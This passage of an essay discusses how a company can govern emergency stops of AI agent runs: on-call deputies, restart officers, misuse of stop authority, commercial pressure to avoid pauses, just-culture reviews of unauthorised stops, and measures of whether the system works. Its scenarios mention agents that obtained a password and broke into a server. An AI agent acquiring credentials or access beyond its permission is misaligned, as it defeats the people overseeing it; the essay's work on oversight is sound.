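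If a manager calls at 02:41 and says that the other company agreed to a test, she can no longer reopen the route based on her memory alone. The deputy needs to see the agreement. If it turns up in somebody's inbox on Monday, the block was needless and cost $20,000, and the run's owner learns to attach agreements before a test. If nobody finds one, then before the agents run again, the restart officer asks how they got the password.

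The rules could still fail. If the deputy sleeps through the call, the engineer has to wait until 02:27 before she and a security colleague can revoke anything. If the security colleague doesn't answer either, the engineer is back in her original position, except that the route is already blocked.

### Needless stops, sabotage and misuse

Broad authority to stop a system will cause some needless stops. These do little direct harm when the cuts are small, but a test that someone interrupts twice a week may become useless, and its owners will be tempted to work around the controls. The company could fix whatever causes the false alarms, but it should still expect some needless stops and the loss of some valuable work.

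An outsider could also use the system for sabotage, either by stealing an on-call engineer's account and blocking every run in the company, or by faking evidence that leads honest employees to block them. The company can require a second person's approval after one account has made, say, three cuts in an hour, but this would slow an honest engineer who is facing an attack on many systems at once.

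Misuse by the company's own staff is harder to recognise because the motive may be sincere. Suppose an employee who signed July's open letter on slowing AI development blocked a harmless run as a protest. Written triggers would help, since the employee couldn't point to a leaked password or forbidden connection. But they wouldn't stop someone who exaggerated an ambiguous alert, and the record of who cut what, and why, would show a pattern only after several stops.

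Responsibility can also disappear when many people share it, as it did among the riders at Davis station. A company should therefore assign each alert to one named person who must decide, while everyone else merely has permission to act. One person should also sign the approval for each restart, even if several give advice, because when five people sign, each can assume that the others checked. The named person may become a scapegoat, however, which is one reason to have a fair review.

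### Commercial pressure

Pressure to release products is the hardest problem to solve with a table of roles, because the executives under that pressure can change the table. OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

A company can reduce the pressure by planning for stops. If a release schedule includes two weeks for interruptions, a two-day pause doesn't delay the release. The board should also see every case in which someone overruled a request to stop, and only the board should be able to remove the restart officer.

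The commercial cost of a visible pause is uncertain. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the November delay, WPXI reports, so investors didn't immediately punish the company. One day's share price is weak evidence, since other news also moves it and the real cost would come later if a competitor pulled ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

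If the chief executive and board both want a run to continue, no internal rule can fully protect a decision to stop it. Anthropic's promise to delay, for example, depends partly on how far along its competitors are. The useful checks on a chief executive and board are outside the company.

### Reviewing a stop that nobody authorised

Even with better rules, an employee will occasionally exceed her authority. Her colleagues will notice how the company treats her in the review afterwards, and that will affect what the next employee does.

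Many airlines and hospitals use an approach called *just culture*, which the psychologist James Reason helped to develop in the 1990s. People can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment, but the organisation still disciplines those who act recklessly. A common version, associated with the engineer and lawyer David Marx, separates three kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | Meaning | Example from a disconnection | Usual response |
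|---|---|---|---|
| Error | She did something she didn't intend | She means to block one run and types the name of another | Support her and fix the confusing screen |
| Risk-taking | She chose to take a risk that she didn't recognise or wrongly thought justified | She skips the call to the lead because he never answers | Coach her and find out why people skip the call |
| Recklessness | She knew of a serious, unjustified risk and ignored it | She revokes credentials that she knows a hospital depends on, without checking for a safer way | Discipline her |

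An unauthorised stop doesn't always fit these categories. The engineer who revokes all the credentials on her own knows she is breaking a rule, so she hasn't made an error, but she may have had very good grounds. Reason's approach is useful here because it includes checking whether the rule was available, clear, correct and workable. If a rule leaves the decision to one person and that person is asleep, the rule isn't workable, and whoever wrote it is partly at fault.

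In the *substitution test*, which Neil Johnston proposed in the 1990s, reviewers consider whether a competent peer would probably have done the same in her position. If so, blaming the individual makes little sense, since the company would expect the same result from her replacement. Reviewers could show three engineers from other teams the logs as they stood at 02:20 and ask each separately what they would have done.

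The engineers who judge a stop shouldn't know whether it turned out to be needed. In a 1991 experiment, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in cases where patients had been harmed. Some read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, with every other detail the same. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Similarly, engineers who know that a stop was needless would probably judge it more harshly.

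Another weakness of the test is that peers may share a bad habit, as pilots do when they continue unstable approaches. If reviewers used the test to blame people as well as excuse them, it would count against a pilot who followed the rule against it. Reviewers should therefore use it only to excuse people. When peers say they would have acted differently, reviewers need to ask whether the peers would have been right.

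The review should also cover people who didn't act. OpenAI's on-call staff on June 27 might well pass the substitution test, since other responders could easily have made the same judgment. That would be a reason to change the training and triggers rather than punish the staff.

Someone outside the run's chain of command should lead the review. The employee should see the evidence, have a chance to answer it, and receive the conclusion in writing. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed say they never received a written conclusion.

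### Whether fair reviews increase reporting

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for most mistakes if they reported them promptly, and kept the reports confidential. Peter Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic control service, wrote that reports rose from about 15 in the year before the new system to about 980 in its first year.

The law also made it an offence not to report, so protection from punishment can't explain all of the increase. Still, the increase suggests that controllers had previously left many events unreported.

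Evidence from hospitals is more mixed. Amy Edmondson studied eight hospital units in the 1990s and found that staff reported more medication errors where nurse managers were more open about mistakes. This was probably because nurses there felt safer admitting errors, though a study of eight units can't establish that. Marc Edwards's survey of American hospitals, published in 2018, found that most had adopted just culture, but measures of how staff expected managers to respond to errors had improved little, perhaps because announcing a policy doesn't persuade people who have seen a colleague punished.

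These studies concern people who report mistakes, and none measures whether a fair review makes anyone more willing to stop a dangerous system. It is reasonable to expect some effect, because reporting a mistake and stopping a system both expose an employee to blame. But a nurse who reports an error costs her hospital little, whereas the engineer may have to explain a $400,000 loss.

### When discipline is fair

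A fair company would judge an employee by what she knew and did, and not by whether she turned out to be right.

Suppose an engineer who dislikes a colleague revokes all the credentials for his run without looking at the logs, even though the infrastructure lead is sitting nearby. Investigators then discover that the colleague's agents were breaking into a server. The stop was necessary, but the company would be right to discipline her, since she had no evidence and could have asked the lead. The company could also fairly discipline someone who was justified in cutting off a system but then deleted the record of it, or refused to hand back control when an authorised person arrived.

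Suppose the engineer blocks the route at 02:20 under the original policy, after taking all the steps described earlier, and on Monday somebody finds the test agreement in a lawyer's inbox. Her stop was unnecessary, but disciplining her would be unfair, because she did everything the company could reasonably expect and the missing agreement wasn't her fault. Disciplining her would also teach her colleagues to do nothing in a similar situation.

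If the engineer revoked all the credentials needlessly, her decision is harder to judge. If the block had failed, the logins were continuing and nobody had answered for an hour, most competent engineers might have done the same. The company could decide that she needs more training, but it shouldn't make her pay for a loss that a deputy on duty might have prevented. If she never tried the block, a warning would be reasonable whether or not the break-in was real.

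Reviewers can check their fairness by imagining the opposite outcome. Before they punish an employee for a stop that proved needless, they should be able to explain what she did differently from someone they would thank for a stop that proved right.

### Measuring whether the system works

A company should follow several measures together, because staff can improve any one of them without making the system safer.

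| Measure | What would be a warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a trigger to the first cut | The slowest cases take hours | Staff may cut too quickly to improve the figure |
| Calls that a deputy answers within 15 minutes, including surprise drills | More than a few go unanswered at night | Deputies may learn when drills usually happen |
| Stops that proved needless | There are none, or so many that people ignore them | Teams may disagree about what counts as needless |
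| Triggers after which nobody stopped the run | Staff gave no written reason | Staff may copy the same reason each time |
| Agents still running after a drill that should have stopped them all | Any that nobody knew about | The drill may cover only well-documented systems |
| The same problem within 30 days of a restart | It happens more than rarely | A restart officer can avoid it by approving nothing |
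| Time that harmless runs spend waiting to restart | It keeps increasing | Owners may stop reporting problems to avoid the wait |
| Employees whose access doesn't match their authority | The number grows after people change jobs | The list of authorised people may be out of date |
| Discipline after necessary and needless stops | Similar conduct leads to different penalties | There may be too few cases to compare |

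The number of needless stops is the easiest measure to misread. If the agents set off triggers regularly, a year without a needless stop more likely means that people are afraid to act than that they are judging well. To help find out which is true, the company could describe the engineer's screen at 02:10 in an anonymous survey and ask employees whether they would block the route, whom they would call, and what they think would happen to them on Monday.
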